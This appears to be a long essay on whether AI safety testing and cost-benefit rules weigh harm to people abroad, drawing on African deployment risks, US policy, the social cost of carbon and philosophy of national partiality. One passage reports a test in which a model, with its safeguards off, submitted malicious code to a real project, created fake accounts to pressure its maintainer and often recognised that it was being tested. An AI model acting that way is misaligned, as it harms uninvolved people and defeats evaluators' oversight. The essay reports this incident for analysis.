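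Ireri and colleagues do not quantify this pathway, but a simple example shows how it could work. Suppose a model gives wrong advice in 200 of every 10,000 consultations. In the well-staffed hospital where evaluators test it, doctors catch 95% of the errors, so 10 patients get the wrong treatment. In a rural clinic, one nurse sees every patient and the laboratory often has no power. If she catches half of the errors, 100 patients get the wrong treatment, ten times as many as in the hospital, even though the model's error rate is the same.

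Suppose one of the errors is mistaking the early signs of a dangerous infection for malaria. The mistaken advice is the hazard, and the lack of laboratory tests and second opinions is the vulnerability. Exposure is high because so many clinics use the same model. If a single doctor makes this mistake, another clinic may still recognise the disease, but a thousand clinics using one model could all send infectious patients home in the same week. By the time health officials notice the pattern, the patients may have infected their families and the staff who treated them. Deaths could then reach the thousands, or the cost could pass the threshold of 5% of GDP that Ireri and colleagues propose.

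It would be difficult to show that AI was a necessary part of such a disaster, as their definition requires, because an overworked nurse might have missed the infection even without the model. AI tools can also make clinics safer. The UN panel cites research in Kenya in which clinical AI support improved patients' outcomes, so delaying such a tool until someone has tested it everywhere could cost lives. Testing it first in a few of the clinics that will use it would catch many local problems with a much shorter delay.

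The people at risk may not be online. Ireri and colleagues describe how AI-generated incitement could pass from the internet to radio, text messages and conversation, and reach people who have no way to check it. A tester would miss this by looking only at what the model shows its user, without asking where the text goes next and who might act on it.

### Model risks and deployment risks

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, argues that international safety work concentrates on the wrong part of the problem, at least for Africa. She distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what an AI system can do, such as deceiving people or helping with biological weapons. Deployment risks come from how organisations use the system and from the society around it. A model could pass every frontier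 safety test and still cause the deployment harms she describes, such as credit scoring that excludes informal workers and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal.

She adds that many safeguards assume working courts, reliable electricity, strong regulators and an active press. A company's transparency report can protect people if journalists expose the problems in it and a regulator acts. Without such journalists and regulators, the company can publish the same report and continue as before.

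The distinction is useful but imprecise. Orembo counts a medical translation model that fails in an untested language as a deployment risk, but the failure comes from a limit on what the model can do, and its developer could find it by testing that language. By contrast, a welfare system without appeals is the choice of the government that runs it, and a developer in California would not discover that choice by testing the model more thoroughly. Better tests by developers would therefore address only some of the harms on her list, and domestic governments would have to address others.

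The UN panel supports much of her argument. The General Assembly established the panel in 2025, and its 40 members, whom the UN describes as independent of any government or company, published their preliminary report in July 2026. They found that people in the Global South are disproportionately exposed to AI risks because they rely on foreign software, have less capacity to limit the damage, and live where AI systems perform worse because of gaps in the data. Evidence about AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. The report reflects broad but not unanimous agreement among the members.

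Its most alarming example is the machine translation of Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Software has translated "smallpox" as "syphilis", and has changed a statement that a patient received intravenous antibiotics to say insecticides instead. Such an error could harm a patient who never used the software. The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use in a language or culture unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested them for it.

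The panel also wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and environment. Today, companies largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. An American company may know very little about a clinic in Tigray whose staff, in turn, may know very little about the company's tests.

### Whether tests for catastrophes protect everyone

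Defenders of current testing can reply that the worst dangers cross borders. A new pathogen created with a model's help could kill people in every country. A test that leads a company to block such help protects people in Dakar as much as in Boston, even if the testers were thinking only of Boston.

Ireri and colleagues accept a version of this argument for misalignment, where a model fails to do what people intended, because they argue that it arises from training methods and model designs that developers use everywhere. A model that has learned to exploit a badly chosen target will do so in Lagos as well as in London. Unfamiliar conditions in Africa may expose the fault without creating a new kind of fault.

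Cyber testing can also benefit foreigners. The UN panel reports that advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program used worldwide. Once programmers fix such a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. But a hospital with old computers and no technician may install it months late, and in the meantime attackers can study the fix to learn how to exploit the flaw.

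This is a good defence of tests for pandemics and for attacks on widely shared software. It does not apply to harms such as errors in a Tigrinya-speaking patient's discharge notes or a scam that takes a Kenyan's savings. Nor does it justify testing only in English, because an attacker in Boston can translate a request into Zulu. For this reason, the Forum recommends that jailbreak tests cover more languages than other tests do, including languages that few people use with the model. A government that cared only about its own citizens would still have reason to pay for those tests.

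### Government testers and their aims

Much international testing work goes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). Kenya is the only African member, and no members are from Latin America or South Asia.

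Governments founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network works on methods for measuring advanced AI and does not approve models for release.

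Membership affects which populations the tests cover. The organisers of the ten-language exercise wanted a mix of languages with more and less training data, but they also needed native speakers on the institutes' staff. They included Telugu, even though India is not a member, but not Bengali, Hausa or Amharic, each of which has tens of millions of speakers.

Orembo points out that the institutes' access to unreleased models depends on voluntary arrangements with companies, and that countries without an institute have to rely on evidence from elsewhere. She proposes a regional institute under the African Union, since few of Africa's 54 countries could afford their own. A regional institute could test many more African languages, but it would still need companies to give it access.

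The United States has its own voluntary scheme, which President Trump ordered in June 2026 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the aims are to strengthen America's cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country ahead in AI.

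Officials use classified benchmarks to measure how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days. Developers can also work with the government to choose which partners get early access, partly to secure critical infrastructure.

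Outsiders cannot check whom this arrangement protects. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that officials had finished the framework but did not plan to publish it. The covered models, the thresholds and the list of trusted partners were all secret, so the public cannot tell whether the list includes any foreign hospitals or power companies.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests for some dangers beyond cyberattacks. It has agreements with major developers to check models for national security risks before release, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical threats, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that the Center has completed more than 40 such evaluations.

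People abroad will benefit from this work when they face the same danger as Americans. But the stated aims give testers no reason to test a model in Tigrinya or check whether it will write scams in Swahili. American and foreign interests can also conflict over cyberattacks. The NSA defends American government systems but also collects intelligence from foreign networks, so it could benefit from a model that is good at breaking into those networks.

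### A test that reached a stranger

A safety test can itself put people at risk. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

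The maintainer was a non-user who had not agreed to take part in the test. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could also have reached the software's users in any country. A risk assessment for this test therefore needed to consider strangers on the internet as well as the institute's own staff and systems.

The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. But when researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a tester who had only asked about its values could have been reassured. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to predict what they would do outside a test.

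Removing internet access makes a test less realistic. But medical researchers normally have to ask people before including them in a trial, and AI testers cannot ask everyone a model might contact. Testers can instead have the model work on copies of real projects in a closed network and, before switching off its safeguards, check that it cannot get out.

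## How cost-benefit rules weigh harm abroad

When testers find that a model could hurt people in another country, someone still has to decide how much that harm counts against the benefits at home. The standard method governments use for such decisions is cost-benefit analysis, in which officials put a money value on as many of a rule's effects as they can, then subtract the losses from the gains. In American climate policy, leaving out people abroad made the estimated harm about seven times smaller.

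### Circular A-4

US federal agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations. OMB issued it in 2003, rewrote it in 2023, and returned to the 2003 version in 2025.

The 2003 text, which the White House included in a report to Congress, asks agencies to focus on benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States. An agency that chooses to study effects abroad should report them separately. Under this domestic-only accounting, a Kenyan student in Boston counts because she lives in the country, and an American in Nairobi counts because he is a citizen. The agency can report effects on his Kenyan neighbours in a separate table, but not in the main total.

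OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) kept the focus on Americans "in many circumstances" but described four situations in which agencies might include noncitizens abroad in the main analysis. Three depended on what Americans stood to gain. Two of these let agencies use foreign effects as a proxy when effects on Americans, or on national interests such as security, were hard to estimate directly. The third let agencies count global effects if doing so might lead other countries to regulate the same harm. In the fourth situation, legal obligations required or supported counting global effects.

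Agencies that counted a rule's benefits to people abroad generally also had to count what those people would pay to comply with it. OMB also wanted the main analysis to include burdens on foreign visitors, such as fees and delays at the border. An agency introducing AI to screen travellers would have had to consider the people the system wrongly delayed.

The Trump administration rescinded the 2023 text in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 one. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no further change to the circular through June 2026, so the 2003 text appears to be in force. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also returned the companion guidance for federal programmes to its 1992 version in April 2025.

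Little AI policy has gone through this process. Agencies must do the full analysis only for regulations with large economic effects, roughly $100 million or more a year. The requirement doesn't cover the Californian and New York laws, which state legislatures wrote, or the federal scheme for testing frontier models, which is voluntary. Export rules come closer to needing a full analysis. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which licenses American exports, classed its January 2025 rule on AI chips and model weights as significant. The government's regulatory agenda lists the repeal of that rule as "Other Significant", a category below the one that requires a full analysis.

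In December 2023, the Department of Health and Human Services finalised a rule requiring makers of certified health-record software to disclose information about predictive algorithms. Its estimate of the rule's costs and benefits dealt with American hospitals and software companies. No published analysis under Circular A-4 appears to put a value on the harm a frontier model could do abroad.

### The social cost of carbon

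The effect of counting harm abroad is better measured in climate policy, where successive US administrations have priced the same harm with and without damage to other countries. The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). A tonne emitted in Ohio warms Bangladesh as well as Ohio, so most of the damage falls outside the United States.

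The estimates also depend on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future effects. If an event causes $100 of damage in 100 years, that damage is valued today at about $14 at a rate of 2%, $5 at 3% and 12 cents at 7%.

The table gives the main figures for a tonne emitted in 2020, in dollars of 2018 or 2020.

| Administration | Whose damage counts | Discount rate | Cost per tonne |
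|---|---|---|---|
| Obama (2016 estimate) | The whole world | 3% | $50 |
| Trump, first term | The United States | 3% | $7 |
| Trump, first term | The United States | 7% | $1 |
| Biden (2021 interim estimate) | The whole world | 3% | $51 |
| Biden (2023 estimate) | The whole world | 2% | $190 |
| Trump, second term | No uniform figure | – | – |

Changing the scope from the world to the United States, with the discount rate held at 3%, cut the cost from $50 to $7. Raising the rate to 7% then cut it to $1. Each change reduced the figure by a factor of about seven, though the second factor is rough because the $1 is rounded. The split in dollars, $43 for scope and $6 for discounting, is misleading because it depends on the order of the changes. If the agencies had raised the rate first, discounting would have accounted for most of the fall.

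Both the $51 estimate and the later $190 estimate are global, so the increase does not reflect a change in scope. At a discount rate of 2.5%, the 2021 method gave $76 and the 2023 method gave $120, so the newer climate and damage models raised the estimate by a little more than half. The rest of the increase came from a lower discount rate.

For many AI harms, the choice of whom to count would matter far more than discounting. At a 7% discount rate, a scam that takes $100 from someone next year counts as a $93 loss today, but it counts as zero if the analysis excludes the victim because she lives in Kenya.

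The second Trump administration has largely stopped pricing carbon. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that new guidance from the acting head of OMB's regulatory office revoked the $190 figure. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies that they would need to price emissions in "few to none" of their decisions and should consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more. Clark argued that the uncertainties were too great and that dollar figures would mislead the public. Friedman reported the reply of Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped develop the social cost of carbon, that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

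Clark has a point about false precision, since the estimates have ranged from $1 to $190. But leaving a harm unpriced has the same effect on the total as pricing it at zero. The chance that a frontier model helps someone start a pandemic is at least as hard to estimate as climate damage. An official who applied Clark's reasoning to AI would also have to leave out much of the harm to Americans.

### Reasons for a global or a domestic total

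Reciprocity is the main practical reason for counting harm abroad. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and each tonne of carbon does $5 of damage in every one. A country that counts only its own losses will spend up to $5 to prevent a tonne that does $50 of damage. If all ten count global losses, each will spend up to $50 per tonne, and each will benefit from the other nine's cuts. If only one country counts global losses, it will spend up to $50 per tonne for $5 of benefit to itself.

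The argument therefore depends on whether other governments follow. Canada has based its carbon values on the American global estimates, which is some evidence that they do, but it is hard to show that those estimates caused any particular cut in emissions. On AI, American regulators would gain if Chinese regulators counted harm to Americans, because anyone in the United States can download Chinese models.

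Harm abroad can also affect a country's own citizens, either through trade, migration or disease or because they live overseas. OMB told agencies in 2023 to include such effects even when their main analysis covered only Americans. When it helped set the 2021 carbon figure, OMB had concluded that the available models missed so many of these effects that any domestic number would be an unreasonable underestimate. But even when these effects are included, a foreigner's death counts only to the extent that it harms Americans. If a wrong diagnosis kills a farmer in Malawi and no American is affected, the domestic total doesn't change.

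Supporters of counting only domestic harm appeal first to statutes, because an agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. The law professor Daniel Farber wrote in Legal Planet that the Clean Air Act clearly focuses on how air pollution affects the United States. Courts haven't treated this argument as decisive. A federal appeals court accepted the Energy Department's use of global carbon damages in 2016, and in 2020 a federal court in California struck down a rule partly because the government had counted only domestic damage from methane. The argument would also be weaker for an agency applying a definition like California's, which refers simply to deaths of "people".

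The other argument is that governments are accountable to taxpayers, so benefits should count only if they go to the people who bear a policy's cost. Gayer and Viscusi, in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Benefits*, give the example of a city, which judges its spending by the benefits to its own residents, not to people in nearby rural towns. Taken literally, though, the principle would require counting foreigners in the analysis of a risky model's release, because some of them bear its cost.

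Agencies can at least report both domestic and global totals. Viscusi, who reviewed the draft of the 2023 circular for OMB, recommended reporting domestic benefits whenever an agency reports global ones. Hay and Xie (2023) pointed out that the draft let agencies skip the domestic figure if they could not practically separate it, and the final version kept that exception. Reporting both totals shows readers how much of the result depends on people abroad, but someone must still choose which total to use for the decision.

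### What a death abroad is worth in dollars

An analysis can include everyone and still give some deaths very little value. Economists price a death using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average, so that is the value of a statistical life. American agencies use figures close to that.

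People with less money can pay less for safety. When economists have no good survey from a poorer country, they usually scale a rich country's figure by income:

foreign value = domestic value × (foreign income ÷ domestic income)^elasticity

The elasticity describes how strongly willingness to pay rises with income. At zero, every death has the same value, and at one, the value rises in proportion to income. Take an average income of $80,000 at home and $2,000 abroad, with an elasticity of one:

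$13 million × (2,000 ÷ 80,000) = $325,000

If the value placed on preventing a death rises in proportion to income, an elasticity of one, forty deaths abroad equal one at home. With an elasticity of 1.5, which some economists use for poor countries, a foreign death is worth about $51,000, and roughly 250 equal one American death. The Environmental Protection Agency used an elasticity of one in the research behind the $190 carbon figure, so even the most global American estimate valued a death in Malawi far below a death in Ohio.

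Economists have a reasonable defence of using a lower value of life in poorer countries when the people at risk are also paying for the safety. If Malawi's government used the American value, it might spend $10 million to prevent a single road death when its citizens would rather have clinics and schools. The lower figure reflects how they would choose to spend their own money. This defence doesn't apply when an American company decides whether to fund a safeguard for Malawian patients, because their low incomes limit only what they could pay, and the company isn't asking them to pay.

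American agencies scale the value of a life by income only for people abroad. They use one value for rich and poor Americans, so a death in Mississippi counts as much as a death in Massachusetts.

Analysts can correct for income with distributional weights, which give an extra dollar more value when it goes to a poorer person. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, published by the think tank Equitable Growth, recommends them as a way to overcome bias against people with low incomes. In the example above, a dollar might be worth 40 times as much to someone with a fortieth of the income. Multiplying $325,000 by 40 gives $13 million again, so the two adjustments cancel out. An assessor who scales the value of a death by income but omits the weights is choosing whose harm counts, even if they describe it as a technical adjustment.

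### A release that helps at home and harms abroad

Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow the release of a model. It expects a benefit of 100 and a harm of 30 at home, and a benefit of 20 and a harm of 120 abroad. The harms already allow for how likely they are. With w as the weight on people abroad, the formula for net value gives:

V = (100 − 30) + w × (20 − 120) = 70 − 100w

| Weight on people abroad | Net value at home | Weighted net value abroad | Total |
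|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +70 | 0 | +70 |
| 0.1 | +70 | −10 | +60 |
| 0.7 | +70 | −70 | 0 |
| 1 | +70 | −100 | −30 |

The release breaks even when the loss abroad is given a weight of 0.7, so an official who thinks a foreigner's interests count half as much as a compatriot's should approve it, and one who thinks they count four-fifths as much should refuse. Under the 2003 circular, the main total would be +70, and the loss of 100 abroad would appear separately, if at all.

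Income scaling can change the result even if the weight stays the same. Suppose the foreign harm of 120 consists entirely of deaths, valued at the American rate, in a country with a fortieth of the American income. Scaled with an elasticity of one, the harm shrinks to 3, although the number of deaths is the same. If the foreign benefit of 20 is money that people save, it doesn't change. At full weight the total is now 70 + 20 − 3 = 87, which is higher than the 70 the government would get by ignoring foreigners altogether.

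Poor testing has a similar effect. If evaluators worked only in English and missed a third of the harm abroad, they would record 80 instead of 120. The total at full weight would then be +10, so even a government that counted everyone equally would approve a release that does more harm than good.

### A limit that benefits cannot offset

Some people would reject the release whatever the total, because most of the benefit goes to one group and most of the harm to another. A government could act on that view by capping expected harm to people abroad at, say, 50. This release, with an expected harm abroad of 120, would fail even if the domestic benefit rose from 100 to 1,000. The weight given to harm abroad would then matter only in comparing releases that stay under the cap.

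The developer would then have a reason to reduce the harm itself. If it hired local reviewers and cut the foreign harm to 45, the release would meet the cap. Its total at full weight, ignoring the reviewers' pay, would be 70 + 20 − 45 = 45.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive already uses a limit on the risk to each person. It treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the most that a member of the public should normally have to tolerate from an industrial risk imposed for society's benefit. This limit protects people in a small village near a plant as much as people in a large city, whereas a cap on total harm would let a company expose a few hundred people to a very high risk.

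A cap can also block releases that would help the people it is meant to protect. A medical model might save 500 lives in a country and cause 60 deaths through wrong advice. If the cap were 50 deaths, the government would have to refuse the model, and 440 more people would die than if it had approved it. The objection is weaker when the harm falls on non-users who get nothing in return, such as people whose faces appear in fake videos. A government could apply the cap only to harm to non-users and let patients, or their own health ministry, decide about the medical model.

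### Attempts to measure the weight

Governments rarely state how much weight they give to foreigners' welfare, but economists have tried to infer it from government spending. In *The limitations of decentralized world redistribution* (2005), Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki did so using foreign aid. In a simplified version of their reasoning, a dollar does 40 times as much good for a person with a fortieth of the income. A government that valued everyone equally would keep sending money abroad until another dollar would do no more good there than at home. If it stops while another dollar would still do 40 times as much good abroad, it is acting as if a foreigner's welfare counts for at most a fortieth of a citizen's. If it expects half the money to go missing, that maximum doubles to a twentieth.

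Using a fuller model, Kopczuk and colleagues found that actual aid levels made sense only if rich countries valued foreigners' welfare far less than their own citizens', or expected much of the money to be wasted. American aid levels implied that the welfare of people in the poorest countries counted roughly a thousandth as much as Americans', or less. That weight has presumably fallen since 2025, when the Trump administration closed the main American aid agency.

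Using that number in the release example would be a mistake, because aid budgets reflect how much voters will give to strangers and contain no information about how heavily voters weigh harm done to them. Many people who give nothing still think it wrong to poison a stranger's well, so a weight for harm could be much higher than a weight for help.

Researchers have also tried to measure the weights inside language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes such as different numbers of lives saved in different countries. From the choices they estimated a utility, or degree of preference, for each outcome, and fitted a curve that can be written as:

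U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives, a describes how much the model responds to larger numbers, and b how much it favours the country. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which the model has no preference between them. By this measure, GPT-4o, which was built by an American company, valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

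The method can turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose two countries have the same a, and their values of b differ by 0.5. If a is 0.5, the exchange rate is e^(0.5 ÷ 0.5), or about 2.7 to 1. If a is 0.1, because the model's preferences depend little on how many people are involved, the rate is e^(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 148 to 1. A large exchange rate may therefore mainly reflect the model's low sensitivity to the number of people.

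Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell raised a different problem in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). Models' stated preferences shifted with small changes in how researchers posed the questions, and the apparent ranking of nationalities largely disappeared when GPT-4o could choose a neutral answer. In October 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium applied the exchange-rate method to newer models and found that most again valued groups of people unequally, although Grok 4 Fast came close to equality. That test also relied on forced choices, so it doesn't answer the criticism.

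The evidence for a stable national ranking inside language models is therefore weak, and GPT-4o is long out of date. Even so, developers use models to grade safety tests, and a grader that favours one nationality could affect which harms reach the deployment review. Developers could check for this fairly easily by giving the grader pairs of cases that differ only in the victim's country.

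## The arguments for counting compatriots more

An official needs a reason to give a foreigner's interests half the weight of a compatriot's. National partiality is the view that a government or citizen may give compatriots' interests more weight than foreigners'. Cosmopolitanism is the view that every person is of equal moral concern wherever they live. The two camps disagree sharply about how much help people owe strangers abroad, but much less about whether they may harm them. Both questions apply to releasing an AI model, which can help people abroad and also harm them.

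### Ties among compatriots

The Oxford political theorist David Miller uses examples from friendship to argue, in *And Who is My Neighbour?*, that most moral responsibilities come from ongoing relationships. If a friend's car breaks down and he has to get to the airport, you should probably drive him there, but a stranger who asked for the same lift would be asking a big favour. Miller considers a nation a relationship of this kind because its members share memories and a culture and want to go on living together. No such relationship joins all of humanity, so in his view people owe more to their compatriots than to other people.

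But nobody meets more than a tiny fraction of their compatriots. Benedict Anderson called nations "imagined communities", and if imagination can unite 340 million Americans, perhaps it could unite eight billion people. Miller answers that people who claim to love all humanity are often insincere, and that a single world community would destroy much of humanity's cultural variety. The point about variety is stronger. It justifies protecting languages and customs, but it doesn't show that a Ghanaian's safety should count for less in an American risk assessment.

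Strong feelings about nationality prove little by themselves. Peter Singer (2004) notes in *Outsiders* that many people once found it just as obvious that they owed more to members of their own race, a view few would now defend. A defender of national ties can reply that a relationship creates duties only if it is valuable in itself and does not rest on injustice, which rules out duties based on white supremacy but not those based on Danish citizenship.

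The philosopher Samuel Scheffler explained in *Boundaries and Allegiances* (2001) why relationships would create duties. Valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means believing that you have reasons to do things for this friend that you don't have for other people. It is less clear that this applies to citizenship, since many people value it mainly for what it gets them.

Scheffler also described a "distributive objection" to special duties. In a version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, an outsider asks why other people should get more benefits just because of their relationships. People in rich countries already gain from living together, and special duties also entitle them to extra help from one another. If British testers work first on risks to British people, someone in Malawi, which has no AI safety institute, loses out twice. Scheffler thought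 the objection had force but did not think it abolished special duties.

### Justice under a shared state

The philosopher Thomas Nagel offers an argument that does not depend on national feeling in *El problema de la justicia global* (2015), the Spanish translation of a 2005 article. A state forces its members to obey its rules and claims to make those rules in their name, so each member is both a subject and, in theory, a joint author. Members can therefore demand a justification for arbitrary inequalities that the rules produce, such as the worse prospects of children born to poor parents.

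Foreigners may suffer from the rules too, but the state does not ask them to accept the rules as their own, so Nagel concludes that it does not owe them the same justification. His example is immigration law, which a state simply enforces against outsiders. Nagel considers such a law acceptable if it does not "violate their prepolitical human rights" (quoted in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice*, 2018). People have these rights whether or not they share a state. Examples are the rights not to suffer violence or slavery.

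The argument seems to favour tyrants. If a government owes equality only to those in whose name it rules, a dictator could escape the duty by giving up that claim and ruling by force alone. Two people in the Pomona class raised a similar worry about monarchies and authoritarian states. Nagel replies by reading "in their name" broadly. Even a colonial government expects its subjects to uphold its laws and claims to serve their interests, so it owes them justice. This reading covers most governments, but not rulers who use force without claiming anything of the kind.

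In his article, Nagel recognises duties to people in other states that go beyond charity, though a Carnegie Council summary says he recognises only duties of charity. He holds that everyone has basic rights against everyone else, that people must rescue those in immediate danger when they can do so without serious sacrifice, and that a state may expect others to leave it alone only if it does not harm them. His theory would allow the American government to spend more on AI tutors for American children than for Malawian ones, but it gives no reason to discount the death of a Malawian killed by an American AI model.

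Nagel admits that his view is convenient for people in rich countries, but adds that this does not make it false. He finds it hard to choose between this view and cosmopolitanism, and says only that his view is probably correct.

### The government as its citizens' agent

Officials would probably give a simpler argument. Citizens choose a government, pay for it and can vote it out, so it works for them much as a lawyer works for a client. Officials should therefore put citizens' interests ahead of foreigners', as a lawyer should put a client's interests ahead of a stranger's.

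This argument supports favouring compatriots more strongly when a government is giving help than when it is causing harm, because hiring an agent does not give the client new moral permissions. If I may not poison my neighbour's well, I may not pay someone else to do it. Likewise, if Americans may not endanger Ghanaians for a small convenience, their government may not do it on their behalf.

One-sided advocacy also depends on a fair system around it. Robert Goodin (1988) points out in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* that lawyers may press their clients' cases with full force only if everyone has a lawyer. Likewise, he argues, states should not press their own citizens' claims strongly against people who have no advocate. He was thinking mainly of refugees, but he includes people whose government is unable to protect them. Most people in the world have only a weak advocate,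 because their government has little influence over the companies that build frontier models.

### Counting everyone equally

Singer's *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, prompted by a famine in Bengal, makes the best-known argument for counting harms to foreigners and compatriots equally. It argues that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". Anyone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should therefore wade in, even if it ruins an expensive set of clothes. Distance makes no difference to how bad a death is, so a person who can save a stranger in Bengal for the price of the clothes has the same duty.

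Miller objects that the passer-by in Singer's pond example is the only person there, whereas millions of people could answer a famine appeal and nothing singles out any one of them. This objection is reasonable for charity but much weaker for frontier AI, because only the developer can retrain a closed model or delay its release. That singles out the developer much as being alone at the pond singles out the passer-by.

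In his later essay, Singer proposes that people may favour a group if an impartial observer could approve of the practice. Parental love passes this test, because suppressing it would take constant coercion and the children would probably be worse off. In the early days of Israel's more radical collective farms, members raised all the children together and frowned on special affection, but mothers crept into the nursery at night to kiss their own.

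Nationality does worse on the same test. Singer considers three reasons from the philosopher Christopher Wellman for worrying more about economic inequality within a country than between countries. Inequality at home can corrupt politics and let some citizens oppress others, and people tend to compare themselves with their neighbours. Singer gives these reasons some weight, but thinks that extreme poverty abroad is more urgent. The three reasons also concern the gap between rich and poor, so they have little bearing on how much a foreigner's death should count.

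Since the eighteenth century, critics have complained that universal concern is too much to expect of human nature. Singer answers that most people feel no natural love for their compatriots either, outside wars and other crises. If weak feelings cancel duties to foreigners, they should cancel many duties to fellow citizens too. Governments make up for weak feelings at home by collecting taxes, and they could make up for weak feelings toward foreigners by requiring AI companies to test for harm abroad.

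Goodin instead argues that special duties to compatriots get all their moral force from the general duties everyone has to everyone else. Some general duties are carried out better when one person is in charge. If a hundred people rush into the sea to save one swimmer, several may drown, so a beach appoints a lifeguard. A hospital assigns each patient a particular doctor for a similar reason. States are responsible for their own citizens in the same way. If the lifeguard fails to act, the other people on the beach still have a duty to help.

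This theory supports putting compatriots first only where the division of labour works. Goodin himself thinks it often fails, because some states have too few resources for the people in their charge. Singer adds that, when he wrote, $1,000 was three times the average annual income in some countries but would barely support an American family for a month. On grounds of efficiency alone, a rich country should therefore give much of its help abroad.

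The lifeguard theory can seem to permit too much interference. Critics told Goodin that it would let a poor state volunteer to become a rich one's colony. He replied that this would follow only if its people did not care about governing themselves and the colonial power really looked after them. For AI, the theory suggests that rich countries should help a Kenyan institute test models, but it gives them no general right to decide for Kenya which models are safe.

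### Harming and failing to help

Goodin shows that the law often requires governments to be more careful about harming foreigners than about harming their own citizens. A state may conscript its citizens, tax their income abroad and take their property if it pays compensation. It may also dam a river within its borders or permit factory fumes at the expense of its own people. It generally may not do these things to foreigners in other countries. This counts against the view that special ties simply make every duty stronger, because governments would then have to be more careful about harming their own citizens.

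Goodin also gives the example of nuclear liability. When he wrote, American law capped the liability of a civilian nuclear operator at $560 million. If an accident at the Fermi reactor near Detroit had polluted Canada, the cap would have limited what American victims could recover, but international law would not have recognised it for Canadians. If a country capped the liability of AI developers, the cap would presumably not bind foreign victims either.

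One explanation is that citizens belong to a scheme in which they make sacrifices and get benefits in return. Foreigners outside it get none of the benefits, so the state has no right to demand the sacrifices from them. Goodin doesn't think mutual benefit is the real basis of citizenship, since states also look after severely disabled people who will never be net contributors and often deny full rights to foreign workers who are. But under his own theory, too, states should leave foreigners roughly as they found them. He uses international law only as a rough guide to settled moral opinion, and powerful states helped to write that law, so his examples from it are suggestive rather than conclusive.

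The philosopher Thomas Pogge defends a similar principle, that special relationships can increase what we owe to our associates but cannot reduce what we owe to everyone else. If two friends promise to help each other, for example, it is still just as wrong for them to rob a third person. Miller, who defends national partiality, also says that people's main duty to outsiders is not to harm them. The harms he lists include killing, exploitation, theft of natural resources and destruction of the environment that people live on.

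A believer in national partiality could therefore give foreigners low weight when a company withholds benefits from them but full weight when it harms them. A cost-benefit analysis would need separate weights for benefits and harms to represent that position, and the formula for net value has only one weight for each group.

### Three cases

If an American company builds a model that is good at diagnosing tropical infections and sells it only in the United States, people abroad are no worse off than before, so this looks like a failure to help rather than a harm. Singer's principle would still require the company to share the model unless doing so meant a comparable sacrifice. Miller asks for less, but he accepts what Cicero called duties of liberality, which are duties to help others when we lose almost nothing by it, such as letting a stranger take a light from our fire. He says a country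 acts illiberally if it refuses to share technical advances out of spite or to stay ahead. Running a large model costs money, so this duty would probably cover published research more fully than free access to the model.

Withholding a model can also be a harm. If a clinic in Uganda dismisses its laboratory technician because it has the model, and the company then cuts off access, patients may be worse off than if the clinic had never had the model. Miller recognises duties that come from explicit or implicit promises, and a company that encouraged the clinic to rely on its model has arguably made such a promise.

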